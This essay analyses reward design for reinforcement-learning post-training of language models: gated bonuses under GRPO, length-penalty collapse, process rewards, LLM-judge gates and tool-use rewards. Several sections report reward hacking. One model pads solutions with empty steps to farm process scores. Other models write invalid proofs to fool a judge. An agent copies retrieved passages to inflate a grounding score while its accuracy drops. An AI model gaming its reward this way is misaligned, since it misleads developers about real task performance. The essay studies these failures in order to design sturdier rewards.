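The gate has no effect on groups in which every answer is correct. If the four answers with s = 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 are all correct and w = 0.3, their rewards are 1.30, 1.15, 1.15 and 1 under both the sum and the gated bonus. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as in the all-wrong group, and again these don't depend on w. At 95% accuracy, 66% of groups of eight are all correct, so on easy questions the secondary reward determines most of the updates.

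The longest correct answer becomes less likely even though nothing is wrong with it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) attributes this to the advantages in a group summing to zero, so some correct answers must fall below the mean whenever their rewards differ. It recommends choosing the strength of the length penalty in a short trial phase, so that an answer of average length with the group's top reward before the penalty usually keeps an advantage of at least zero. This can still fail when every answer in the group earns that top reward.

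The shift from correctness to brevity is easiest to see without the division. Under the gated bonus, a correct answer's advantage is

A_i = (1 − p)(1 + wm) + w(s_i − m)

where p is the share of correct answers in the group and m is their average s. The first part rewards being correct, and the second compares the answer's s with those of the other correct answers. As p approaches 1, the first part disappears. With seven of eight answers correct, m = 0.5 and w = 0.3, a correct answer falls below the baseline only if its s is under about 0.02. With all eight correct, any answer with a below-average s does.

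*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) argues that wrong answers in a mixed group also distort a length penalty on correct ones. Wrong answers earn 0, which lowers the baseline. If half the group is correct and the correct answers average 1,000 tokens, each correct answer's length is in effect measured against 500 tokens instead of 1,000. This lowers the advantages of all the correct answers by the same amount, so it makes being correct worth less but doesn't make the penalty favour short answers more strongly. A gated bonus makes being correct worth more, because it adds wm to the value of a correct answer.

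*APR* avoids the loss of control in all-correct groups by using DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. For this to work with a secondary reward, the filter has to use correctness alone, because the combined rewards within these groups usually differ.

A gated bonus can also have no effect. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct rollout in a group by the same factor. The group's mean and standard deviation grow by that factor too, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus. Under standard GRPO, a gated bonus can teach the model something beyond correctness only if s differs among the correct answers in a group.

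All this assumes that the gate tests actual correctness. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* studies training without known answers, where the most common answer in the group counts as correct. If all the rollouts agree on a wrong answer, each one passes the gate and receives the secondary reward. The group then gets the same advantages as an all-wrong group would if the rewards were added.

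### Apple's experiment with a diffusion language model

In *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models*, work done at Apple, Jazbec, Olausson and colleagues (2026) compared adding rewards with multiplying them. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, not necessarily left to right. At each step it predicts a token for every blank, and a separate rule decides which predictions to keep. Keeping many at once is fast but usually makes the answer less accurate.

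The experiment trained only that rule and kept the language model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, frozen. The policy was a network with about 300,000 parameters. At each step, it used LLaDA's confidence at each position, which positions were still blank, and the step number to give each blank a probability of being revealed. Answers had 256 positions in eight blocks of 32, so each took 8 to 256 steps.

Jazbec and colleagues trained the policy on about 15,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. They used GRPO with groups of eight and did not divide by the standard deviation. LLaDA always chose its most likely token, so the rollouts in a group differed only in which positions the policy revealed at each step.

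For an answer that took k of the T = 256 allowed steps, the two rewards were:

- product: c × (1 − k/T)^α
- sum: c − α × k/T

Here α sets how much speed counts. With α = 1 and s = 1 − k/T, the product is cs and the sum is c + s − 1, so this comparison was between a bare product and an additive reward with w = 1.

The measured reward rose in both runs. Training was stable with the product, but with the sum the policy learned to reveal a whole block at once, taking the minimum of 8 steps on every problem and often getting the answer wrong. Jazbec and colleagues attribute the sum's failure to groups in which every answer is wrong, which are common early on because the policy starts from scratch. If seven wrong answers take 128 steps and an eighth takes 8, the sum gives the fast one an advantage of +0.41 and the others −0.06.

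A weight of 1 is very high, though. If c is 0 or 1, a correct answer that uses all 256 steps earns 0 under the sum, and a wrong answer in 8 steps earns −0.03. This raises the possibility that the collapsed policy was simply the best one under that reward. The accuracies in the paper allow a rough check, comparing 8-step answers with those of a slower policy from the main experiments:

| Test set | Steps | Accuracy | Expected reward under the sum |
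|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 20.6% | 0.17 |
| GSM8K | 50.7 | 76.6% | 0.57 |
| MATH | 8 | 7.6% | 0.04 |
| MATH | 64.6 | 31.9% | 0.07 |

The slower policy would have earned about three times as much reward on GSM8K and slightly more on MATH. These figures are approximate, partly because the training runs took their correctness rewards from an earlier project and may have used a different scale. Still, the collapsed policy was probably far from the best available, even when judged by the summed reward. The updates produced a bad policy that the expected rewards alone would not have predicted. Further training would also have had trouble changing it, because once every rollout reveals each block at once, all eight answers are identical and all the advantages are zero.

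All-wrong groups may be only part of the explanation. At w = 1, in a group of eight with one correct answer, a wrong answer gets a positive advantage if it takes more than 32 fewer steps than the group's average. Adding the rewards could therefore have reinforced fast wrong answers in mixed groups too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

It also compared the formulas at only one value of α. At α = 0.1, a wrong answer could not get a positive advantage in a mixed group of eight, and advantages in all-wrong groups would be ten times smaller because no division cancels the weight. The sum might have worked at that setting. The result is good evidence that a heavily weighted sum can wreck training, but weak evidence about small weights.

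With the product, only one of two training runs converged at α = 10. In a finer search with one training run per setting, values of α from 4 upward produced either a policy like the one at α = 3 or a much faster one like the one at α = 10, but nothing in between.

The expected rewards probably explain this. On GSM8K, one of the learned policies takes 46.2 steps and is 75.5% accurate, while the fastest takes 10.3 steps and is 35.2% accurate. With the product reward, the slower policy earns more until α reaches about 4.8, where both earn 0.29. On MATH, the switch comes at about 3.3. An intermediate number of steps doesn't earn more, since a simple rule that takes 32 steps on GSM8K is 46.9% accurate and would earn only 0.25 at α = 4.8. Near the switch, small chance differences in training could determine which policy is learned, and the faster one is less than half as accurate.

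With a gated bonus where s = 1 − k/T, the slower of these two policies would score higher at every weight w on both test sets. That would protect accuracy, but a developer who wanted the 10-step policy could not get it by raising w.

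## Length penalties and the collapse into short answers

Reasoning models usually write more than they need, so the first cuts in length reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) interrupted a 7-billion-parameter model partway through its reasoning on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, and made it answer. After three quarters of its reasoning, the model still solved more than 90% of the problems it had solved with its full reasoning. After half, it solved about 75% of them, and after a quarter, nearly 50%. A length reward can therefore remove a lot of padding before it does harm. But a shorter correct answer always gets a higher reward, so the only thing discouraging further cuts is the reward lost when answers become wrong.

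### Designs in use

Developers use at least four designs, which differ mainly in how they treat wrong answers:

| Design | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on all answers | Longer ones earn less | Longer ones earn less |
| Bonus on correct answers only | Longer ones earn less | Length has no effect |
| Asymmetric rule | Short ones gain, long ones lose | Long ones lose, short ones don't gain |
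| Product with a budget | Those at or over the budget earn nothing | All earn nothing |

Han and colleagues give the bonus only to correct answers. They compare each correct answer with the shortest and longest correct answers in its group. With their settings, the shortest correct answer receives a total reward of 2.19, the longest receives 1.05, and a wrong answer in the right format receives 0.1. This is a gated bonus with a high weight, w = 1.2.

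The asymmetric rule comes from *ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It measures how many standard deviations each answer's length is from the group's mean, and converts this into a score between −1 and 1 that is positive for short answers. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 plus 0.3 times the score. A wrong answer gets 0.1, but if it is longer than average, the rule subtracts 0.3 times the size of the score. An earlier penalty, used for the model Kimi k1.5, scaled lengths linearly between the shortest and longest answers in the group. On that scale, one answer that runs to the token limit shrinks the differences between the other answers' scores. The conversion in *ERR+* avoids this.

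Under this rule, a wrong answer cannot gain reward for being short, but it can still get a positive advantage. A group of four wrong answers might contain a quick guess, two medium-length attempts and one attempt that runs to the length limit. The longest loses about 0.18 and the other three receive equal rewards, so GRPO gives the longest an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58. The quick guess becomes more likely, but no more so than the medium-length attempts.

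Jiang and colleagues normally apply the rule after a first phase of training with a different reward. When they used the rule alone on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its answers became 20% shorter and its accuracy hardly changed, going from 63.0% to 62.9%. But they chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether longer training would have led to a collapse.

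Zheng and colleagues use the product with a budget, which they set to the median length of the group's correct answers. With their settings, any correct answer shorter than about 87% of the median earns the full reward of 1. Shortening an answer further earns nothing more, so the budget works almost like a pass mark. As answers get shorter, the median and the pass mark fall with them, so at least half of the correct answers always fail.

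With a fixed budget of 12,000 tokens, the outputs of a 9-billion-parameter model shrank by only 12.4% in 40 training steps, because many answers already fit within it. With the same length score but the median length as the budget, they shrank by 42.5% in 16 steps.

The default version cut tokens by 46% on the 9-billion-parameter model, 42% on the 35-billion model and 19% on the 122-billion model. Average accuracy fell by 0.02, 0.68 and 0.10 points, respectively. Zheng and colleagues got the best balance around steps 16 to 24 and stopped there, so the method depends partly on early stopping.

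### Should wrong answers be shorter too?

A gate leaves the length of wrong answers unpenalized, though these are often the longest answers and many contain little reasoning. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined small models fine-tuned on the long reasoning of larger ones. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, repetition accounted for more than 60% of the wrong answers. One answer contained the word "wait" 577 times and never reached a result. The paper penalizes the length of wrong answers to keep a model from wasting tokens on problems it cannot solve.

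In their experiment a correct answer earned 0.9 and the right format 0.1. The penalty rose with length to 0.1 at the limit of 4,096 tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong. They first trained each model without the penalty, then continued with or without it. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Model | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 68.2%, 686 tokens | 71.4%, 496 tokens |
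| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 70.0%, 672 tokens | 71.2%, 405 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 77.2%, 1,929 tokens | 80.4%, 1,105 tokens |

The penalty shortened the answers without lowering accuracy, and Zhang and colleagues report no collapse. The size of the penalty also seems reasonable. Using all 4,096 tokens incurs a penalty equal to the expected reward from an 11% chance of a correct answer, so giving up early is better on a problem the model almost never solves. But when every answer in a group is wrong, the size of the penalty no longer matters, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

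Han and colleagues tested the choice directly by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the length reward on correct answers only, and again with it on all answers. They also varied the weights on correctness and length. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

| Length reward | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 58.9% | 4,765 |
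| None | 0.9 | 0 | 62.4% | 3,974 |
| Correct answers only | 0.9 | 1.0 | 63.3% | 2,710 |
| Correct answers only | 1.0 | 0.9 | 61.8% | 3,243 |
| Correct answers only | 1.5 | 1.0 | 62.4% | 4,547 |
| Correct answers only | 1.0 | 1.5 | 60.3% | 4,482 |
| All answers | 0.9 | 1.0 | 60.2% | 4,658 |

Rewarding brevity on wrong answers made outputs longer than they were with no length reward, rather than causing a collapse into short answers. Han and colleagues explain that a short wrong answer then earns about as much as a long correct one, which weakens the pressure to shorten correct answers. That could explain why outputs shrank less, but not why they grew longer than with no length reward.

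Judging by the other rows, the result favours gating only weakly. With the gate in place, changing the weights moved the average length from 2,710 to 4,547 tokens, and raising the weight on length to 1.5 made the answers longer. The differences between gated runs are almost as large as the difference that Han and colleagues attribute to the gate.

### Lee's experiment on collapse

Lee and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that length rewards can cause a collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, for 1,200 steps with standard GRPO, using groups of 16 and an 8,192-token reasoning limit. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH-500, using 5,553 tokens on average.

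Their main comparison starts from a gated bonus with w = 0.3 and adds a length term for wrong answers, with weight v:

c + 0.3cs − v(1 − c)s, where s = 1 − ℓ/L

They tried v = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 once each. They ran the correct-only version (v = 0) twice with different seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH-500:

| Reward | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,200 |
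|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only, seed 1 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 88.0%, 3,937 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 84.4%, 2,255 |
| Correct only, seed 2 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 80.6%, 1,634 | 67.8%, 970 | 59.6%, 591 |
| v = 0.01 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 76.0%, 1,598 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 65.8%, 901 |
| v = 0.05 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 83.8%, 1,823 | 62.8%, 832 | 61.8%, 991 |
| v = 0.10 | 86.8%, 3,874 | 87.6%, 2,912 | 82.8%, 1,812 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

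At step 400 every run looks like a success, with shorter answers and almost no loss of accuracy. So does a separate run with a plain penalty of 0.3ℓ/L on all answers, which scored 86.8% with 3,279 tokens at step 400 but 68.0% with 561 tokens at the end. An experiment that stops early could therefore miss a collapse, which is a reason for caution about the good results with mild penalties.

Lee and colleagues conclude that a continuous length term on wrong answers causes a "structural" collapse, even with a weight of 0.01. They attribute the collapse of a correct-only run to chance, calling it "stochastic." But two seeds are too few to tell whether the extra term changed anything. Four of the five runs collapsed. If the reward made no difference and one run survived by luck, the survivor would be a correct-only run 40% of the time. The correct-only run that collapsed also had almost the same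 average length as the v = 0.01 run at steps 400, 600 and 800.

### The sign of the penalty

The formula creates a larger problem for the conclusion. A wrong answer earns −vs, and s is highest for short answers, so the term penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones. The theory in the same paper instead assumes a wrong-answer reward of −vℓ, which penalizes long ones more. The formula has the same sign in the general equation, the main table of formulas and the appendix, so it is not an isolated misprint.

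If the training code used the formula as printed, the extra term should have slowed the collapse. The results are consistent with this, since accuracy began to fall sharply by step 600 with v = 0.01, by step 800 with v = 0.05 and by step 1,000 with v = 0.10. Lee and colleagues expected larger weights to speed up the shortening and attributed the timing to fluctuations early in training. With one run per weight, the order could be chance, but the experiment provides no evidence that a larger weight made the collapse worse.

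The paper's broader count looks stronger, but its totals don't match and some of its classifications are doubtful. All eight methods with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others. That makes 14, while the paper describes 11 configurations. GRPO-LEAD, a published method that collapsed, gives every wrong answer −1 whatever its length in the version that Lee and colleagues list, so it is really a correct-only reward. ReCut, which also collapsed, gives wrong answers −1 divided by their length, which penalizes short ones most. Of the formulas listed, only the plain penalty of 0.3ℓ/L makes long wrong answers earn less than short ones. The six others include runs rewarded for accuracy alone, which had no length reward to cause a collapse.

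The model also earned 1 for a well-formed answer with its result in a marked box, and this format reward may have acted on wrong answers in every run. An answer cut off at the token limit has no box, so it missed this reward. In a group where every answer was wrong, the answers that finished in time would then have had a positive advantage, even under the "correct-only" reward. This probably mattered mainly early in training, when more answers reached the limit. Training on accuracy and format alone shortened the answers by 26% without lowering accuracy.

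A plain penalty can still cause a collapse, as in the run with 0.3ℓ/L. The arithmetic of all-wrong groups explains how this could happen. The experiment does not show that a weight of 0.01 on long wrong answers is enough to cause a collapse because, according to the printed formula, no run tested that.

### When correct answers become too short

The correct-only collapse also needs explaining, since wrong answers earn nothing for being short. A rough check using the MATH-500 results suggests that the collapse lowered the model's reward, so it can't be explained by short, less accurate answers earning more. Under the gated bonus c(1 + 0.3s), the run that later collapsed would have earned about 1.05 per question at step 400 but only 0.76 at step 1,200, less than the untrained model's 0.97.

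The collapse therefore more likely comes from the updates than from the highest-scoring policy. With 16 rollouts, a question that the model gets right 99% of the time produces an all-correct group 85% of the time, and each of these groups gives a full-sized push toward shorter answers, whatever the length penalty's weight. This is a simpler explanation than the one Lee and colleagues give, which is that advantages grow without limit as the lengths of correct answers converge. Those advantages stay bounded, just as they do in all-wrong groups.

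Training on harder questions should counteract this push toward short answers, since longer answers to them are more often correct. But as answers get shorter, the model gives only wrong answers to more of these questions. Under the gate, a group of only wrong answers has no effect on training, so the questions that most need long answers stop contributing, while training on the easy ones still favors short answers. If the model learns to be brief in general, it will then lose accuracy on the hard questions. This explanation fits the results, although no experiment has isolated the effect.

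It also fits the run that Lee and colleagues call stable. They define a collapse by a low token count on MATH-500 together with a fall in accuracy of at least 5% that lasts 200 steps or more. This run finished 4.2 points below its best score, and 3.4 of those points went in the last 200 steps. On harder tests it had already lost far more:

| Test | Untrained model | Correct only, seed 1 | Penalty on all answers |
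|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.8% | 84.4% | 68.0% |
| MATH-Hard | 76.4% | 70.9% | 40.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.3% | 33.2% | 32.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% |

On OlympiadBench, the surviving run did hardly better than the collapsed run that penalized all answers. It may have been heading for the same collapse as the others, only more slowly. Across the five runs in the main comparison, accuracy stayed near its starting level while answers averaged more than about 2,500 tokens, was mostly between 76% and 84% at 1,600 to 2,300 tokens, and fell below 70% at shorter lengths. The surviving run had only just reached the lengths at which the others began to fail.

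The same run also shows that a correct-only bonus can shorten wrong answers indirectly. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the average response length fell by 38% even though nine tenths of the final answers were wrong.

### Weights that respond to accuracy

To get most of the reduction in length without the collapse, a developer can lower the length penalty when accuracy starts to fall. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, did this with the reward c − λℓ, which penalizes all answers for length. After each training step, they raised λ if accuracy was above 62%, roughly the model's starting accuracy, and lowered it if accuracy was below, by 0.001 times the difference. They never let λ fall below zero.

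With a fixed λ, accuracy and length both fell sharply after about 100 steps. The adaptive λ rose at first, then fell to zero by about step 100 and stayed near zero. Training answers settled at an average of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, down from about 5,000. On nearly all the test sets, the adaptive version was more accurate than the fixed one at a given length, and its accuracy was less than four points below the original model's.

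This is evidence against the claim that only a correct-only reward can be stable, but it is not strong evidence that a lasting penalty on wrong answers is safe, because the penalty was nearly absent for the last 320 of the 420 steps. The fixed penalty was probably also very harsh. The adaptive version started with λ = 0.001 per token, which subtracts 5 from the reward for a 5,000-token answer, while a correct answer earns only 1. When Su and Cardie adjusted λ at a tenth of the rate, the penalty stayed high for too long and the model collapsed.

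The remedy of Lee and colleagues, ACOER (Adaptive Correct-Only Efficiency Reward), combines a similar control with a gate. It makes three changes to the usual penalty:

- Only correct answers earn the length bonus.
- The bonus measures length against a moving budget, equal to 85% of the recent average length of correct answers and never below 512 tokens.
- The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2% per update. It shrinks by 5% if average accuracy has dropped by two points or more over the last 100 steps.

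After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the untrained model. It also kept its accuracy on harder tests, with 78.1% on MATH-Hard and 55.3% on OlympiadBench. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 30.0% to 36.7%, a difference of two problems. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH-500, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, which is still much higher than with the static correct-only reward at a similar length.

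This result comes from a single run, however. Even if ACOER collapsed half the time, as the static reward did, one run would have an even chance of looking stable. Lee and colleagues also lowered the starting weight from 0.3 to 0.02 alongside their other changes and report results only for the complete method, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one change.

The moving budget is the least convincing of the three. Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed limit gives larger and larger bonuses for small savings as answers get shorter. But with a linear score, each token saved under a fixed limit L is always worth the same amount, 1/L, while a shrinking budget makes each token worth more. The shrinking budget also keeps the target below the current average, much like the moving median of Zheng and colleagues. The printed formula takes the logarithm of zero or a negative number for any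 correct answer at least 2% longer than the recent average, so the training code must have cut the score off somewhere.

The adjustable weight is a more plausible safeguard, but it has two gaps. It cannot weaken the push toward short answers in all-correct groups as long as the division cancels the weight. It also compares accuracy only with its level 100 steps earlier, so a steady loss of 1.5 points per 100 steps would never trigger it, even though the model would lose 15 points over 1,000 steps. Su and Cardie's fixed reference would catch this decline.

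Lee and colleagues also found a possible early warning of collapse. In runs that collapsed, the share of groups in which every rollout earned the same reward passed 50% about 200 steps before accuracy fell, while in stable runs it stayed below 35%. Frequent testing is also important. Zheng and colleagues reproduced ThinkPrune, which lowers the token limit in stages, and tested it every 20 steps. The method tended to shorten answers too far before the loss of accuracy showed up.

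## Rewards for reasoning quality, evidence and tool use

A length score is crude, but a model can raise it only by writing less. Developers can't measure sound reasoning, good evidence or sensible searching as directly, so they measure signs of these qualities, such as steps that a second model rates as plausible, claims that match a retrieved passage, or calls to a suitable tool. A wrong answer can show all of these signs. Sometimes it deserves the credit, as when a solution has nine sound steps and one mistake. In other cases, the model has learned to produce the signs without the qualities they are meant to indicate.

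When a reward for reasoning or evidence goes wrong, the damage is also harder to notice than the drop in token count that a bad length reward causes. The answers may look more careful than before, and only a separate test of correctness reveals the problem.

### Rewards for every step

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented an early case. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). A correct answer earned a reward of 5, and a process reward model added a score of up to 1 for each step.

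They labeled the steps for training that reward model by having another model continue each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. This label measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step contributed anything. A step that consists only of the words "Understand pattern" contributes nothing but doesn't prevent a right answer, so by this definition it should get a high score.

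The scores were added up over the steps, so there was no limit to what a solution could earn. Six empty steps at 0.95 each add up to 5.7, more than a correct answer earns. In one example, the trained model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote a string of empty steps that scored above 0.9, then continued until its steps were single words and an emoji. Those last steps still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the total reached 146.42, as much as 29 correct answers.

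Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, for example, a step that scores 0.95 adds nothing to the total reward and a step that scores 0.4 subtracts 0.3, so extra steps can never raise the total.

*Differencing*, called Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets nothing because the correctness reward already covers it. Four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.7 earn 0.1, −0.15, 0.95 and 0. These rewards add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and would do so however many steps followed it. Starting from any later step except the last, the process rewards also add up to that step's score. Training can therefore still credit a good step, but the step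 gains nothing from padding after it. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, also makes intermediate rewards cancel.

The results below are for the MATH test set. Greedy accuracy is the accuracy when the model always picks its most likely token, and sampled accuracy is the accuracy when it samples tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
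|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correctness only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With process reward, after one of five epochs | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With clipping | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With differencing | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With clipping and differencing | 31.44% | 28.20% |

The unlimited process reward made the model much worse than before training. The remedies removed the damage but improved on rewarding correctness alone by only about one point. In further tests on six models, combining both remedies improved nearly every measure.

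Gao and colleagues padded reference solutions with nonsense or repeated steps and compared the rewards before and after. Two more familiar safeguards, a fixed penalty per step and dividing the reward by length, did less well. With either one, a padded solution could still get a higher reward than the original.

A correctness gate alone would not have solved this problem either, because a correct solution with a hundred empty steps would still have earned far more than a concise one. The guarantees for the gated bonus hold only if the secondary reward has an upper limit, so a score summed over steps needs a limit before a gate can help.

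Gao and colleagues limited the process reward, so they did not need a gate. Under differencing, a wrong answer can earn at most 1 and a correct one earns at least 5. Dividing by 5 gives an additive reward with w = 0.2. PPO also doesn't divide by the standard deviation as GRPO does, so small differences between wrong answers don't automatically produce full-sized updates. Several later designs that use GRPO give the process score only to correct answers. Some developers do the reverse and use process scores only in groups with no correct rollout, because correctness provides no learning signal there.

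### A gate on a judge's score

One of the gated designs comes with a direct test of the gate. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, trained models on mathematics problems with three linked parts, the last of which usually asks for a proof. During training the model also saw hints, which were solutions to the earlier parts. A language model, o3-mini, compared each answer with a reference solution. It decided whether the answer was correct and gave the reasoning a score p from 1 to 5. The reward was

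0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

Apart from its scale, this is a gated bonus with w = 2/3. Tu and colleagues wanted a gate because a proof question states the conclusion to be proved. A model can write invalid steps and then copy that conclusion, and the result may read like a proof.

They compared this "hard" gate with a "soft" gate, which let wrong answers earn some reward, and with a plain weighted sum:

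| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 45.65% | 21 |
| Soft gate | 41.30% | 19 |
| No gate | 39.13% | 18 |

This order is expected from the arithmetic of all-wrong groups, but the gaps are only two and three problems. Three training runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems, so chance differences between runs are about as large as the gap to the soft gate. In another comparison on the same test problems, Tu and colleagues found a gain of 15.2 points with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3 to 26.1. With that much uncertainty, the test can't reliably detect a difference of 4 or 6 points.

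Tuning is another problem. Tu and colleagues tried nine combinations of the reward's two constants, the 0.6 and the 4, with the hard gate, but they report no similar search for the versions without one. The 45.65% comes from the best combination. The other eight average 41.6%, about what the soft gate achieved, and the worst gives 39.37%.

One useful feature of the experiment is that each group contained only two rollouts. In a group of two, standard GRPO's advantages depend only on which answer earned more. The judge could not give a wrong answer more than 3, so if the plain sum kept the same weights, a wrong answer earned at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7. Pairs with at least one correct answer then produced the same update with or without the gate. Pairs of wrong answers had no effect with the gate, but without it the model learned to prefer whichever wrong answer the judge found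 better argued. If the three-problem gap between the hard gate and the sum is real, it comes from those pairs. They would have been common, since a model with a 40% chance of solving each problem gets both answers wrong 36% of the time.

Tu and colleagues also report a rate of reward hacking, which they define as the share of wrong answers with a process score of at least 3. It was 34.2% without a gate, 18.7% with the soft gate and 0.0% with the hard gate. The 0.0% figure is probably not evidence that the hard gate stopped the model from writing persuasive wrong answers.

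The gate sets the reward to zero but doesn't change the judge's score p. If the 0.0% counts rewards given to wrong answers, the gate guarantees that result, however persuasive the answers were. If it counts the judge's scores, it conflicts with the hard-gate model's average process score of 3.89 over all its test answers, 45.65% of which were correct. Even if every correct answer scored 5, the average could not exceed 3.37 unless some wrong answers scored above 2. To reach 3.89, about 96% of the wrong answers would have needed a 3, the highest score the judge could give them.

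The average reward fits neither reading. For the process score to average 3.89, correct answers would have to score close to 5. The average reward would then be about 0.46, but Tu and colleagues report 0.35. Some of these figures may describe different sets of answers, such as answers from training. As they stand, the figures give no evidence of how often the model tried to fool the judge.

The gate also depends on the same judge as the bonus. If o3-mini accepts an invalid proof, the proof passes the gate and is likely to get a good process score too. In a blind check of 20 random answers, two authors agreed with the judge on 19. That is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out a weakness that a model could learn to exploit with longer training.

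### Too little searching and too much

Tool use differs from reasoning in that a program can count it. The count shows whether a model called a search engine, but not whether the search was necessary or whether the model used what it found.

*OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that reads two long answers to a question and picks the better one. The judge can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before deciding. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the right answer. It earns up to 0.5 more for using suitable tools, but only if its pick is right, so this is a gated bonus with w = 0.5.

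Hu and colleagues compared the gated reward with two others. When they rewarded only correct judgments, the model avoided the tools, wrote shorter responses and judged less accurately. When they removed the gate and added the tool reward to every judgment, the model searched far too much in both training and testing. They attribute the excessive searching to the reward the model could still earn for good tool choices when its judgment was wrong.

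Doubling the weight of the gated bonus to 1 made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. With a gate, the exact weight seems to matter less than whether tool use is rewarded at all. The case against the ungated reward is less complete. It led to excessive searching, which wastes time and money, but the comparison doesn't include its accuracy, so we don't know how many correct judgments were lost.

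The gate is also weaker here than in mathematics, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. A judge that calls the right tool, ignores the results and guesses earns 0.75 on average, while one that guesses without searching earns 0.5. The gate halves the extra reward for this pointless search but doesn't remove it. A judge that uses the evidence and is right 90% of the time does best, earning 1.35 on average, but a model that hasn't yet learned to use evidence still gains by calling the tool and ignoring the results.

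Rewarding only correctness can also lead an agent to search too much. In the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions with a search engine. With F1 as its only reward, the agent issued many nearly identical queries without getting more answers right. Verma stopped the run after it collapsed at around step 600.

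These opposite results make sense if a reward for correctness gives only weak guidance on how often to search. An extra search rarely changes whether the final answer is right, so the number of searches can drift up or down, depending on the model and the task. A developer who cares about that number has to include it in the reward.

### An agent that looked better as it got worse

Verma used a reward with five parts. F1 measured correctness, and a *grounding* score measured how much of the answer's wording appeared in the retrieved passages. The other three were penalties for the number of tool calls, repeated queries and badly formed calls. The first version added all five parts together.

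At step 500, the agent gave exactly the right answer to about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and the grounding score to about 88%, but the share of exactly right answers had fallen to about 19.9%. A developer watching only the reward would have missed this decline. At step 1,302, the answers reached the length limit and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

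Verma says the agent learned to search a lot and to look well grounded, but at step 1,000 it was making about one query per question, so the record supports only the second part. The penalties had worked, and the weakness was probably in the grounding score. An answer copied from a retrieved passage is perfectly grounded even if the passage doesn't answer the question. Copying after a single search therefore earns nearly the full grounding score and incurs almost no penalties. When the rewards are added, the agent keeps that score even if the answer is wrong.

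The repaired reward multiplies the four behavioural terms by the gate described earlier, F1 × sigmoid(F1):

reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × (w_g × grounding − w_c × cost − w_r × redundancy − w_a × invalid calls)

The four weights set how much each term counts.

Policy-gradient training never differentiates the reward, which is why it works with a verifier that returns 0 or 1. Verma therefore misdescribes the method when arguing that the gate has to be smooth because a sudden jump from 0 to 1 would make the reward impossible to differentiate and the updates unstable. A smooth gate can still help because it lets the behavioural terms distinguish between partly correct answers, which a gate that opens only for perfect answers would treat alike.

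The gate has a side effect that Verma doesn't discuss. Because it multiplies the penalties as well as the bonus, an answer with an F1 of 0 receives no penalty for ten redundant searches. The reward therefore doesn't discourage endless searching on questions the agent can't answer. To limit searching on those questions, a developer has to leave the search penalty outside the gate, which brings back some of the risks of an additive penalty. The trade may be worthwhile, since redundant searches waste the same resources whether or not the answer is right.

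Verma reports that the gate stopped the hacking. In a later comparison, however, a run without the gate did worse than the gated one but didn't collapse. The sum may therefore explain the loss of accuracy better than it explains the collapse at step 1,302. The second collapse rules out the original length limit as the only cause, but it doesn't show that the sum was responsible.

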